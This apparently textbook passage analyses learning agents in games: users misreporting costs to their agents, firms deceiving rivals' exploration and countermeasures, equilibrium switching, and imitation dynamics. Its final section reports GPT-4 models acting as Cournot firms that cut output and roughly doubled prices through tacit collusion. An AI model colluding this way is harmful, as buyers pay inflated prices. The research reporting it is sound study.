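User 1 earns exactly what it would if it chose its output first and firm 2 then responded, which economists call the Stackelberg outcome. Firm 2's best reply is $45 - \tfrac12 x_1$, so a firm that moved first would earn $x_1(45 - \tfrac12 x_1)$, which is largest at 45 units. A false report achieves the same outcome because it shifts agent 1's best reply but not agent 2's. The agents therefore settle at the point on agent 2's best-reply line that user 1 selects through its report.

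Moving first normally requires a commitment. A firm that had announced an output of 45 would want to cut it to 33.75, its best reply, once its rival had settled at 22.5. An agent told the true cost would make that cut, but one that works with a cost of 17.5 stays at 45, which is its best reply at that cost.

Kolumbus and Nisan discuss the link to moving first in finite games, where even a player with a dominant action can gain by misreporting. Consider this game, in which the row player's payoff comes first:

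| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 2, 2 | 4, 0 |

The row player always earns 1 more by playing bottom, so if both users report their true payoffs, the agents learn to play bottom and left, and the row user earns 2. If the row user reports payoffs that make top look better, its agent plays top, the other agent learns to play right, and the row user earns 3. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that a player with a dominant action can gain this way whenever moving first would lead to a different outcome, as long as the user can misreport enough of its payoffs.

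### When both users misreport

User 2 can play the same trick. If the users understate their costs by $m_1$ and $m_2$, user 1's profit is

$$u_1 = \left(30 + \frac{2m_1 - m_2}{3}\right)\left(30 - \frac{m_1 + m_2}{3}\right),$$

and its best choice is $m_1 = 22.5 - m_2/4$. The same formula holds for user 2 with the roles reversed, so in equilibrium both understate their costs by 18. Each reports 22, makes 36 units and earns 648. The next table shows what happens when each user chooses between reporting 40 and reporting 22. User 1's profit comes first.

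| | User 2 reports 40 | User 2 reports 22 |
|---|---|---|
| **User 1 reports 40** | 900, 900 | 576, 1,008 |
| **User 1 reports 22** | 1,008, 576 | 648, 648 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Reporting 22 is better for each user whatever the other does, but both earn more if both are honest.

These numbers agree with Kolumbus and Nisan's Theorem 2, which covers all duopolies with linear demand and constant unit costs. In the equilibrium between the users, total output is at least as high as under honest reporting (here 72 instead of 60), so the price is no higher (58 instead of 70). If both firms still produce, neither user earns more than it would if both were honest. (One line of the proof gives the honest total as $(a - c_1 - c_2)/3b$, where $a$ is the price at zero output, $b$ is the price slope and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs. The numerator should be $2a - c_1 - c_2$. The conclusion survives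 the correction.)

Two misreporting firms sell at the same price as four honest ones. By the same calculation, $n$ misreporting firms charge the price that $n^2$ honest firms would, so three misreporting firms sell at 49, the price in the earlier market with nine honest firms.

The theorem also covers users who drive a rival out of the market. Suppose firm 2's true cost is 75 and firm 1's is still 40. Under honest reporting, firm 1 makes about 41.7 units and earns 1,736, while firm 2 makes 6.7 and earns 44. In the equilibrium between the users, user 1 reports a cost of 20. Its agent makes 55 units, which lowers the price from 81.7 to 75, firm 2's true cost, and firm 2 stops producing. User 1 earns 1,925, and buyers pay less than under honest reporting even though only one firm is still selling.

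Kolumbus and Nisan prove that in their Cournot duopolies, reporting costs honestly is an equilibrium only if at least one firm would produce nothing when both report honestly, or if both firms have zero costs. The second case depends on their model's rule that reported costs can't be negative. Without it, users with zero costs would want to report negative ones.

Misreporting doesn't always make the users worse off as a group. In the following variant of matching pennies, the row player wants to match and the column player doesn't:

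| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Bottom** | −1, 3 | 1, −1 |

With honest reports, the column agent plays left with probability 2/5, and the row user earns 1/5 on average while the column user earns 1/3. If the row user reports its payoff of 2 as 1, the column agent has to play left half the time to keep the row agent indifferent, and the row user's real average payoff rises to 1/3. But if both users choose their best reports, the row user reports 3 in place of 2, the column user reports 1/3 in place of 3, and they again earn 1/5 and 1/3. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that in all two-by-two games with such opposing interests, users who both choose their best reports earn the same as they would with honest ones.

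In a companion paper, Kolumbus and Nisan find that learning agents can reverse standard advice about auctions. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, people who bid for themselves cannot do better than bidding what the item is worth to them, but users of learning agents can gain by misreporting that value to their agents. In a first-price auction, where people normally bid less than the item is worth to them, users do best to give their agents the true value.

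### Exploiting a rival's exploration

A firm can also mislead a rival that learns only from its own profits. In Tang and colleagues' study of deceptive bandit learning, the firm does this by matching its trial steps to a signal about the rival's trial steps.

Suppose firm 1 makes $x_1 + r\mu_1$ units, where $r$ is the exploration radius and $\mu_1$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. It estimates its profit slope as its profit times $\mu_1/r$, as in the earlier method for learning from profits alone. An honest rival would add its own independent random step, $r\mu_2$. A deceptive firm 2 receives a signal $\theta$ about $\mu_1$ before it acts, multiplies it by a gain $g$, and makes $x_2 + r(\mu_2 + g\theta)$ units. For small $r$, firm 1's profit is approximately

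$$u_1(x) + r\mu_1\frac{\partial u_1}{\partial x_1} + r(\mu_2 + g\theta)\frac{\partial u_1}{\partial x_2}.$$

To find the average estimate, we multiply by $\mu_1/r$ and average over the random steps. The first term disappears because $\mu_1$ averages zero. The second gives the true slope because $\mu_1^2 = 1$. The third would disappear if firm 2's step were independent of $\mu_1$, but the signal makes the two steps correlated. The average estimate is therefore

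$$\frac{\partial u_1}{\partial x_1} + \kappa\,\frac{\partial u_1}{\partial x_2},$$

where the effective coupling $\kappa$ is $g$ times the average of $\theta\mu_1$. Because the bias doesn't depend on $r$, firm 1 can't get rid of it by taking smaller steps. Firm 2's own estimate stays correct on average, because $\mu_2$ is still independent of everything else.

This misleads firm 1, for example, at (30, 30) with $r = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, leaving out firm 2's own random step. When firm 1 tries 31 units, firm 2 makes 30.5 and firm 1 earns 883.5. When firm 1 tries 29, firm 2 makes 29.5 and firm 1 earns 913.5. Firm 1 concludes that each extra unit lowers its profit by 15, although the true slope is zero.

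In the duopoly, the average estimate is $90 - (2+\kappa)x_1 - x_2$. Firm 1 behaves as if firm 2 would match a fraction $\kappa$ of any increase in its output. That is true of its short trial steps but not of lasting changes, because firm 2 cuts back when firm 1 expands for good. Setting the estimate to zero and combining it with firm 2's true best reply gives

$$x_1 = \frac{45}{1.5 + \kappa}, \qquad x_2 = 45 - \tfrac12 x_1.$$

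| Coupling $\kappa$ | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 45 | 22.5 | 62.5 | 1,012.5 | 506 |
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 70 | 900 | 900 |
| 0.5 | 22.5 | 33.75 | 73.75 | 759 | 1,139 |
| 1 | 18 | 36 | 76 | 648 | 1,296 |

With $\kappa = 0.5$, firm 1 ends up at its share of the joint-profit maximum and firm 2 plays its best reply. Firm 2 therefore earns what it would earn by cheating on a cartel. With $\kappa = -0.5$, the deception backfires and firm 1 earns the profit of a firm that moves first.

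The signal doesn't need to be accurate. If firm 2 intercepts it in only half the rounds, $\kappa$ is half as large, and firm 2 can make up for this by doubling its gain. The signal can be a noisy measurement of firm 1's actual output, but it has to arrive before firm 2 chooses its output in the same round.

Tang and colleagues prove that the learners converge to a small neighbourhood of the new equilibrium, which they call the deceptive Nash equilibrium. With suitable step sizes, the mean squared distance after $t$ rounds is at most

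$$\frac{C_1}{r^2t} + C_2r^2$$

for some constants $C_1$ and $C_2$. A small exploration radius lets the learners get closer in the end, but it makes their estimates noisier at first. If they choose $r$ to suit the length of the run, the distance shrinks like $t^{-1/4}$. This is the best possible rate for honest firms that see only their profits, so the deception doesn't slow convergence by more than a constant factor.

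### Limits and immunity

The convergence theorem requires the disturbed game to stay strongly monotone, so the earlier limits on a false term in the slope estimate apply. Here that term is $\kappa\,\partial u_1/\partial x_2$. If $\partial u_1/\partial x_2$ changes at a rate of at most $L$, the new equilibrium is unique if

$$\beta - |\kappa|L > 0,$$

and its distance from the old one is at most

$$\frac{|\kappa|}{\beta - |\kappa|L}\left|\frac{\partial u_1}{\partial x_2}(x^*)\right|.$$

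In the duopoly, $\beta$ and $L$ are both 1, so the condition allows couplings between $-1$ and 1. At $\kappa = 0.5$, the bound on the shift is 30, while the actual shift is 8.4. The bound is loose because it assumes that coupling weakens the pull toward equilibrium, whereas a positive coupling in the duopoly strengthens it. Using the actual pull of the disturbed game, about 1.22, lowers the bound to 12.3. The same approach shows that the equilibrium is unique for every positive $\kappa$, although the general condition covers only couplings below 1.

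The extra variation in its output slightly lowers the profit of the deceiver, firm 2. With a perfect signal and $\kappa = 0.5$, the average loss is $0.75r^2$ per round. At $r = 1$, firm 2 loses 0.75 and gains 239 from the shift in equilibrium. Larger couplings also require more distance between firm 2's output and the limits of its permitted range, so that even its largest trial steps stay within the range.

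The equilibrium doesn't move if the false term is zero there. The term is zero if the signal is uncorrelated with the victim's steps, or if small changes in the deceiver's action don't affect the victim's payoff at the equilibrium. When players make several choices at once, it can also be zero because the signal reveals only the parts of the victim's steps that don't matter for the bias. Tang and colleagues prove that if the false term is nonzero at an equilibrium in the interior of the permitted range, a small coupling always shifts that equilibrium.

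A Cournot firm that produces anything is vulnerable, since its rival's output always affects its profit. But we can protect firm 1 without changing the honest equilibrium by paying it 30 for every unit firm 2 makes. The payment doesn't depend on firm 1's own output, so firm 1's true best reply is unchanged. The false term becomes $\kappa(30 - x_1)$, which is zero at the equilibrium, where $x_1 = 30$. Tang, Javed and colleagues (2024), in *Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking*, give a similar example of two games with the same equilibrium, only one of which is immune. However, if demand changes so that firm 1's equilibrium output is 35, a payment of 30 no longer cancels the bias.

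A deceiver can shift the equilibrium without raising its own payoff. Tang and colleagues give a condition under which some small coupling raises that payoff. The condition requires, among other things, that the victim's choice affects the deceiver's payoff at the old equilibrium. The deceiver must also choose the right sign for the coupling, as the first row of the table shows.

### A simulation and three countermeasures

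Tang and colleagues tested the method on two players who divide their demand between two shared resources. Each player benefits from using a resource but gains less from it when the other uses it too, and exceeding a reference level carries a mild penalty. Without the penalty, each resource would be a Cournot duopoly in which the two players value the resource by different amounts.

The deceptive player received a noisy signal in 75% of rounds and multiplied it by 0.8, giving an effective coupling of 0.6. The exploration radius was 0.25. The players' choices, averaged over 300 runs, approached the deceptive equilibrium.

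| | Honest equilibrium | Deceptive equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's use of the two resources | 0.67 and 2.00 | 0.48 and 1.44 |
| Deceiver's use of the two resources | 2.67 and 1.00 | 2.76 and 1.26 |

The shift improved the deceiver's result by about 1.15, or 14% of its net benefit at the honest equilibrium. We calculate from the published choices that the victim's net benefit fell from about 4.4 to 3.7.

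They then tested three countermeasures, each of which breaks the correlation within a round:

- **Delay:** the deceiver receives the signal one round late, when the victim has already drawn a new random step.
- **Random sign:** after the leak, the victim tosses a private coin and reverses its step if it comes up heads.
- **Resampling:** after the leak, the victim discards its step and draws a new one.

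With any of these in place, the players returned to near the honest equilibrium. The deceiver's extra moves still add noise to the victim's estimates, but the noise now averages to zero.

A random sign or a new draw helps only if the leak happens before the victim acts, as when someone can read a firm's random numbers in advance. It wouldn't protect a firm whose rival watches its actual output and responds in the same round, because that output already reflects the random sign or draw. That firm would have to stop its rival from responding so quickly, for example by having both commit to their outputs at the same time.

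### Deception can raise both firms' profits

In the Cournot duopoly, any positive coupling hurts the victim. This isn't true of every market. *Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking* considers two companies that set prices rather than quantities. They explore with regular waves instead of random steps, so the deceiver only needs to know the frequency of the victim's wave and roughly where it is in its cycle. When the victim tries a higher price, the deceiver raises its own price too, and the victim loses fewer customers than it otherwise would. The victim therefore learns to charge more. These are the results for the paper's example:

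| Coupling | Victim's price | Deceiver's price | Victim's profit | Deceiver's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.3 | 36.7 | 889 | 222 |
| 0.5 | 50.0 | 40.0 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 0.75 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 889 | 889 |
| 0.79 | 58.3 | 44.1 | 828 | 1,000 |

Both companies gain as long as the coupling is below 0.75. The result differs from the Cournot game because the rival raises its price as well when the victim mistakenly charges too much, whereas a Cournot rival expands and takes sales from a victim that makes too little. The model exaggerates what the companies could gain in a real market because it assumes that total sales are fixed, so high prices never drive buyers away.

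The deceiver doesn't need to know anyone's payoff function. It can set a profit target and let a simple rule adjust the coupling until it reaches the target. In this example it can reach any target, but with very high targets, the system is stable only if play starts close to the new equilibrium.

*Deception in Oligopoly Games via Adaptive Nash Seeking Systems* (Tang, Krstic and Poveda, 2026) extends the model to any number of companies. A positive coupling makes the victim behave as if its rivals' products were less attractive than they are, so it charges more. Deceivers with more attractive products have more influence. In this model, prices remain stable whenever the combined size of the couplings is below 1.

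### Secrecy, profits and prices

A user who misreports hides the true cost from its own agent but doesn't need to hide anything from its rival. If user 2 finds out that user 1 has reported 17.5, its best response is to report about 23.1, which raises its profit only from 506 to 570. But a firm that exploits its rival's exploration must hide the link between the two firms' trial steps. The victim could find evidence of the link in the price. In the duopoly, one extra unit from firm 1 normally lowers the price by 1, but with $\kappa = 0.5$ firm 1's trial steps lower it by 1.5 per unit on average. A victim that discovers the link may be able to break it with a coin toss.

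Both methods give firm 1's learner the wrong objective but leave firm 2's best-reply line unchanged, so the equilibrium moves along that line. The player who interferes chooses the direction. User 1 makes its own agent produce more, which raises its profit and benefits buyers by lowering the price to 62.5. Firm 2 makes agent 1 produce less, which raises firm 2's profit and harms buyers by raising the price to 73.75.

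The results also differ when both firms use the same method. If both firms misreport optimally, each earns 648. If both exploit each other's exploration with the same coupling $\kappa$, each produces $90/(3+\kappa)$ units. At $\kappa = 1$, each produces 22.5 units, which maximizes joint profit, and earns 1,012.5. In the price-setting example from *Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking*, mutual deception raised the companies' profits from 889 and 222 to 1,200 and 1,800. But a Cournot firm can always gain by increasing its own coupling while its rival's stays the same, and if both firms keep raising theirs equally, each earns less than it would honestly once $\kappa$ passes 3.

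In larger markets, the deceiver shares its gains with other firms. If one of nine Cournot firms deceives another with $\kappa = 0.5$, the victim's profit falls from 81 to about 58, while the deceiver's rises to only about 87. The other seven firms gain as much as the deceiver from the higher price, without intercepting anything.

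## How small or passing disturbances switch learners between equilibria

When a deceiver in the Cournot duopoly stops deceiving, the firms drift back to (30, 30) because that is the game's only equilibrium. In a game with several equilibria, the effect of a disturbance can persist after the disturbance ends. The size of the disturbance is then a poor predictor of the size of the effect.

### A subsidy that can stop

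Suppose 100 hunters pair up at random and all hunt hare. As before, hunting stag is better than hunting hare only if more than 75% of the others hunt stag. A village then adds a bonus of 3.5 to the reward of anyone who hunts stag, and five hare hunters reconsider before each hunt. After 14 hunts, 70 hunters have switched. If the village ends the bonus then, the hunters go back to hare, but if it keeps the bonus for two more hunts, 80 hunters will have switched and the rest will follow without it.

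The village pays 2,380 in total. Once everybody hunts stag, the hunters together earn 100 more per hunt than they did from hare, so the gain covers the cost within 24 hunts. If the village instead lowered the subsidy as stag hunting spread, always offering just enough to make stag the better choice, it would pay only about 680.

An effect that outlasts its cause in this way is called hysteresis. Where the learners settle depends on the history of the disturbance as well as its current size. Hare hunters don't all switch to stag until the subsidy exceeds 3. Once they have switched, removing the subsidy doesn't bring them back, but a tax of more than 1 on stag hunting would. For any subsidy or tax in between, both equilibria exist, and we can't tell which one the hunters are at without knowing what happened before.

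### Temporary exploration

A disturbance can have a lasting effect without favouring any one action. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, study a smooth form of Q-learning, in which each agent keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth. The agents choose each action with probability proportional to $e^{u/T}$, where $u$ is the action's payoff and $T$ measures how much they explore. They always take the better action at $T = 0$ and choose almost at random when $T$ is very high.

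In the stag hunt, if both hunters explore equally, play comes to rest at a probability $p$ of hunting stag for which

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{4p-3}{T}.$$

Suppose the hunters start at stag and $T$ rises slowly. They still hunt stag about 99% of the time at $T = 0.2$, about 95% at $T = 0.27$, and a little over 92% just below $T = 0.279$. Above that value, the equation has no solution with $p$ over one half, and the hunters move to the only resting point left, where they almost never hunt stag. When exploration returns to zero, they keep hunting hare.

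Leonardos and Piliouras show that one agent's exploration can be enough to move both agents to a different equilibrium. Suppose two hunters both hunt stag, and one starts to explore by choosing between stag and hare at random, with equal probability. Its partner would now earn an average of 2 from stag and 3 from hare, so it switches to hare. When the first hunter stops exploring, its partner is hunting hare, so it hunts hare too. In symmetric games like this one, an equilibrium is called risk-dominant if its action is the better reply to a partner who chooses at random in this way. Hare is risk-dominant, although both hunters would be better off if they both hunted stag.

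In the stag hunt, temporary exploration reduces each hunter's payoff by a quarter. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that, for any number $M$, such exploration divides every agent's payoff by at least $M$ in some games and multiplies it by at least $M$ in others. When agents prefer different equilibria, the result can depend on when and how much each agent explores.

*Catastrophe by Design in Population Games* (Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues, 2020) uses the same effect to help a population abandon a wasteful technology. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, so nobody wants to be the only one to leave the wasteful one. Because choices depend only on the ratio of payoffs to $T$, a tax that halves every payoff has the same effect as doubling $T$. A planner can therefore tax both technologies equally until the old equilibrium disappears, and then remove the tax. In the paper's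 example, the share using the wasteful technology falls from 69% just before the critical point to 15% just after it, and then to zero as the planner withdraws the tax.

The tax works because the efficient technology is also risk-dominant. In the stag hunt, the same tax would move hunters from stag to hare. The tax may also have to be very high. The paper's formula puts the critical level of $T$ in the example at about 0.43, on a scale where full adoption of the efficient technology gives a payoff of 1. If people ordinarily explore at $T = 0.1$, the planner has to take about 77% of everyone's payoff. If they don't explore at all, a proportional tax does nothing, because it never changes which technology has the higher payoff.

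### Rare mistakes that never stop

Now suppose the disturbance is permanent but tiny. In every round, each of the 100 hunters chooses the best reply to what the others did in the previous round, but with a small probability $\varepsilon$ does the opposite by mistake. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) analyse models of this kind in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, and H. Peyton Young published a similar method in the same year.

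The method counts how many simultaneous mistakes it takes to leave each equilibrium. If everyone hunts stag and 25 hunters err, each remaining stag hunter sees only 74 of the other 99 hunting stag, which is just under 75%, and switches to hare. If everyone hunts hare, 76 hunters have to err at once, so that each of them sees 75 others hunting stag. Leaving stag therefore has a probability of order $\varepsilon^{25}$ per round, and leaving hare a probability of order $\varepsilon^{76}$. Over a long enough run,

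$$\frac{\text{time spent at stag}}{\text{time spent at hare}} \approx \frac{\varepsilon^{76}}{\varepsilon^{25}} = \varepsilon^{51},$$

leaving constants aside. As mistakes become rarer, this ratio tends to zero. An equilibrium where the learners still spend a positive share of their time as $\varepsilon$ tends to zero is stochastically stable, and here only hare qualifies.

Each hunter is equally likely to err in either state, so the mistakes themselves don't favour hare. If the error rate depends on the state, the conclusion can change. For example, hunters who are satisfied at stag might pay more attention there and err with probability $\varepsilon^4$, compared with $\varepsilon$ at hare. Leaving stag then has a probability of order $\varepsilon^{100}$, and stag is the stochastically stable equilibrium.

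### Firms that copy the most profitable rival

Rare mistakes can also take learners to a point that isn't a Nash equilibrium. In *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, Vega-Redondo (1997) considers Cournot firms that copy whichever firm earned most in the last round and occasionally do something else by mistake. In the long run they reach the competitive, or Walrasian, outcome (45 units each in the duopoly).

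Without mistakes, two firms that copy each other could stay at any common output $x$. Suppose one of them errs and makes $y$ instead. Both earn the same margin per unit, $90 - x - y$, so the firm that erred earns more than its rival by

$$(y - x)(90 - x - y) = (45 - x)^2 - (45 - y)^2.$$

This is positive exactly when $y$ is closer to 45 than $x$ is. If one firm mistakenly raises its output from 30 to 31 units, its profit falls from 900 to 899, but its rival's falls to 870, so the rival copies it. Both then make 31 units and earn 868 each. A single mistake can move the firms from any other common output to 45, where one mistake is not enough to move them to a different common output.

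At (45, 45), a firm could earn about 506 by cutting its output to 22.5. But its rival would then earn about 1,013, so the firm would copy it and return to 45. The firm's mistake is comparing its profit with its rival's instead of with what it could have earned itself.

*Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extends the result to a wider class of games, including contests for a prize and the shared use of a natural resource. *The evolution of Walrasian behavior in oligopolies* relates the result to evolutionary stability and proves that the evolutionarily stable single outputs are the symmetric competitive ones.

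The argument depends on firms having identical costs. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, show that with the slightest difference in costs, the firms spend some of their time in the long run at every common output. Suppose firm 1's fixed cost is lower by 1, and it mistakenly cuts its output from 45 to 44.5 units. It loses 0.25 relative to firm 2 but is still ahead by 0.75, so firm 2 copies it, without realising that the extra profit comes from the lower fixed cost rather than the choice of output. Through a series of small enough mistakes, firm 1 can lead both firms to higher or lower output. In the paper's laboratory experiments, however, the competitive outcome predicted behaviour well, so the theory may exaggerate how much small cost differences matter to people.

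Memory also changes the result. Alós-Ferrer (2001), in *Cournot versus Walras in Dynamic Oligopolies with Memory*, finds that if imitating firms also remember at least one earlier round, every output between the Cournot and the competitive level (30 to 45 in the duopoly) can occur in the long run.

If both firms make 30 units and one mistakenly makes 31, that firm earns 899. Both remember that making 30 earned 900, so they go back to it. They also go back after a small increase from any other common output between 30 and 45. If one firm cuts its output within this range, its rival earns more than it does, so both keep to the old quantity. Below 30, a firm that makes a small increase raises its own profit and earns more than its rival, so both adopt the higher output. Above 45, a firm that cuts its output loses less than its rival, so both adopt the lower output. The firms' history determines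 where between 30 and 45 they settle.

### Small errors in perceived costs

In *The Price of Uncertainty*, Balcan, Blum and Mansour (2009) ask how much damage small errors can do if an adversary, rather than chance, chooses them. They study potential games, in which a single function falls whenever a player lowers its own cost. Without disturbances, players in these games always reach an equilibrium if they keep lowering their own costs.

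In each step, the adversary multiplies or divides each cost by at most $1 + \varepsilon$ and chooses a player to move. The player then responds to the costs it sees. If $S_0$ is the starting state and $S_t$ the state after $t$ steps, the price of uncertainty is

$$\max \frac{\text{cost}(S_t)}{\text{cost}(S_0)},$$

where the maximum is over all starting states, numbers of steps and choices by the adversary, and cost means the cost to the whole group at the true prices. The good equilibria in the games they study survive the disturbance. What they measure is how far the players can stray.

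One bad case needs only a single driver, whose trip has 20 legs with a choice of two roads on each. One road always costs 1. The other costs $1 + \varepsilon$ on the first leg, $1 + 2\varepsilon$ on the second, $1 + 4\varepsilon$ on the third, and so on. We can write the route as a binary number $b$, with a 1 for each leg where the driver takes the expensive road and a 0 for each of the others. The route's true cost is then $20 + b\varepsilon$.

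The driver starts on the lowest-cost route, $b = 0$, and accepts any route that looks better than the current one. Moving from $b$ to $b + 1$ raises the true cost by $\varepsilon$. But the adversary can hide this difference by raising the apparent cost of one road that only the current route uses, and can make the new route look strictly better by slightly lowering the apparent cost of one of its roads. The driver therefore moves one route at a time up to $b = 2^{20} - 1$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the cost rises from 20 to about 10,500, although no perceived cost is ever wrong by more than 1%.

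The example works because the driver accepts any route that looks like an improvement. A driver who always took the route that looked best would never exceed the minimum by more than about 2%.

This difference matters in larger games too. Balcan and colleagues prove that players resist small errors if they make best replies in random order and the game is $\beta$-nice, which means that

$$\text{cost}(S) \le \beta\,\text{OPT} + 2\Delta(S)$$

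in every state $S$. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of monotonicity.) OPT is the lowest possible total cost, and $\Delta(S)$ is the sum of what each player could save by changing alone. If the total cost is above $2\beta\,\text{OPT}$, the possible savings must be at least a quarter of it. Errors of less than 1/32 can't hide savings that large, so a best reply by a randomly chosen player reduces the potential on average.

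Traffic games in which delays grow linearly with the number of drivers are $\beta$-nice with $\beta = 2.5$. For these games, the theorem implies that the expected cost never exceeds 25 times the starting cost, however many drivers and roads there are. This is a weak guarantee for a commuter, but it rules out the runaway growth in the example above. That growth can occur on the same kind of road network if drivers accept any improvement.

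Other games remain vulnerable even when players make best replies. In consensus games, players in a network choose red or blue and incur a penalty for each neighbour who chooses differently. All red and all blue are equally ideal outcomes, but if some links count more than others, errors of size $\varepsilon$ can multiply the total penalty by $(1+\varepsilon)^n$ with $n$ players. *Price of Uncertainty for Consensus Games* (2025) revisits these games.

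### What one arbitrary player can do

Balcan and colleagues also consider a disturbance in which the adversary controls one player but all costs stay the same. In one of their examples, 50 jobs each take 1/50 of an hour on machine A and an hour on machine B, and another 50 each take an hour on A and 1/50 of an hour on B. Each job's owner wants it on the machine that will finish all its assigned jobs first. If every job is on its faster machine, both machines finish in an hour, and no owner wants to move a job.

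Now a troublemaker puts an extra job on A that takes slightly more than an hour on either machine. A job that stays on A has to wait a little over two hours, but one that moves to B waits exactly two, even though it runs slowly there, so one job moves. The troublemaker then shifts the extra job to B, and one of B's fast jobs moves to A for the same reason. Each machine now has almost two hours of ordinary work. The troublemaker repeats this until every ordinary job is on its slow machine and each machine needs 50 hours.

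If the extra job disappears after any complete cycle, the damage remains. Both machines then have equally long queues, so no job can gain by joining the other queue and lengthening it. The troublemaker has led the jobs through a series of equilibria, each worse than the one before. The result depends on the jobs running at different speeds on the two machines. If the machines are identical, Balcan and colleagues prove that the finishing time is never more than twice the optimum plus the total length of the troublemakers' jobs.

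### How long it takes

An equilibrium that learners reach only after a trillion years matters little in practice. In the stag hunt, we can calculate the average wait directly from the probability that enough learners make mistakes at the same time.

| Hunters | Mistake rate | Rounds until they leave stag | Rounds until they leave hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 14 | 2.7 million |
| 10 | 1% | 8,800 | $2 \times 10^{14}$ |
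| 100 | 10% | 76,000 | more than $10^{52}$ |
| 100 | 5% | 55 billion | more than $10^{74}$ |
| 100 | 1% | about $10^{27}$ | more than $10^{126}$ |

For software that plays 1,000 rounds per second, 76,000 rounds take just over a minute and 55 billion take almost two years. With 100 learners and a mistake rate of 1%, stag would in practice last forever, even though it isn't stochastically stable. The objection is therefore right for large, well-mixed groups that rarely err. The equilibrium they reach depends mainly on where they start and on any large shocks.

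The waits can be much shorter if learners interact only with a few others. Suppose the 100 hunters stand in a circle, hunt only with their two neighbours, and reconsider one at a time. If one neighbour hunts hare, stag yields 2 on average, so one mistake can make the hunters on either side switch. If one of them reconsiders before the first hunter corrects the mistake, both keep hunting hare because each has a neighbour who does, and hare hunting spreads around the circle. At a mistake rate of 1%, about one hunter errs per round, so the whole group can switch within about 50 rounds instead of $10^{27}$.

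Cournot firms that imitate each other can also reach the competitive output without simultaneous mistakes. If two firms start at 30 units and each errs in 1% of rounds by picking a whole number of units from 0 to 90 at random, they come within 5 units of the competitive output after about 400 rounds on average and reach it exactly after about 4,600.

The time an adversary needs depends on its method. The adversary with the extra job can make both machines 50 times slower after only 100 moves by the other jobs. The driver has to change routes more than a million times, and the adversary must choose exactly the right errors at each step, a sequence that random errors would be unlikely to produce. Balcan and colleagues leave open how much their guarantees for random-order play would improve if the errors were random rather than chosen to do harm.

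## Cournot markets run by Q-learners and language models

Firms that copy their most profitable rival mostly end up producing at least the Nash quantity, so the price is no higher than the Nash price. Firms that can respond to their rivals' earlier choices sometimes produce less than the Nash quantity, which keeps the price above the Nash level. This is called tacit collusion when it happens without any agreement or communication.

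### Two ways to keep prices high

Suppose each firm in the linear duopoly makes 22.5 units, half the output that maximizes their joint profit, until either firm departs from that amount, and both make 30 units in every round afterward. A firm that switches to 33.75 earns about 1,139 once instead of 1,012.5, and then 900 in every later round. If each round counts $\delta$ times as much as the one before, a firm gains nothing by switching when $\delta$ is at least 9/17, or about 0.53. The low output is then an equilibrium of the repeated game, although it isn't one in a single round.

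If two firms always make 22.5 units because neither ever tries anything else, the price is again 85, but either firm could earn 1,139 a round by deviating for as long as the other kept making 22.5. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) uses the usual terms for these cases, calling collusion "genuine" if rewards and punishments sustain it and "spurious" if the algorithms have failed to find the profitable deviation.

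A small disturbance can distinguish the two pairs. If firm 1 has to produce 33.75 units for one round, the first pair moves to the Nash equilibrium. In the second pair, firm 2 doesn't react, and firm 1, if it is still learning, finds that a higher output is more profitable.

A Q-learner with memory could in principle learn either pattern. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of what action $a$ is worth in state $s$, where the state records what the firms did in the last round. After earning $r$ and reaching state $s'$, it moves the estimate toward

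$$r + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

A Q-learner counts future rewards, so it can learn to prefer a low output if high outputs tend to lead to bad rounds. Waltman and Kaymak reported collusion among simulated Q-learning firms in a Cournot market as early as 2008.

### GPT-4 as a Cournot firm

In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) had language models make the firms' decisions. In their two-firm market, the price is $300/Q$, where $Q$ is total output. Each firm can also spend up to 15 per period to lower its unit cost, which falls from 1 to 0.5 at full investment. At the Nash equilibrium, each firm makes 150 units, invests the full 15, sells at a price of 1 and earns a profit of 60.

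The prompt instructed the model to maximise profit but did not explain how the price was set or who its rival was. In each period the model received its own past decisions, costs and profits, along with past prices and total output. It could also leave notes for its next turn.

Deshpande and Jacobson ran these tests between August 2024 and March 2025 with GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which were all several generations old by late 2026. The opponent was a firm that always played its Nash strategy, one that played a best reply to the previous period's play, or another copy of GPT-4.

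| Model | Opponent | Runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Fixed Nash strategy | 3 | Nash play in all three |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Fixed Nash strategy | 3 | Nash play in one |
| GPT-4o | Fixed Nash strategy | 3 | Nash play in two |
| GPT-4 | Best replies | 3 | Average prices of 1.00 to 1.01 |
| GPT-4o | Best replies | 3 | Average prices of 0.85 to 1.01 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 9 | Average prices of 1.1 to over 1.8 |

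Runs against the fixed strategy lasted at most 150 periods, and the others lasted 300. The prices in the last row are averages over the final 50 periods.

According to the paper's abstract, prices rise to as much as 200% above the Nash level, which would be three times the Nash price. The results support only about twice the Nash price, with some peaks slightly higher. The firms cut production to as little as half its Nash level, which is consistent with a doubled price, since tripling it would have required a cut to one third.

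Even a doubling is less dramatic than it sounds, because this market has no joint-profit maximum to compare it with. Buyers spend 300 in total whatever the price, so the firms' joint profit keeps rising as output falls. In the linear duopoly, by contrast, full collusion raises the price only from 70 to 85.

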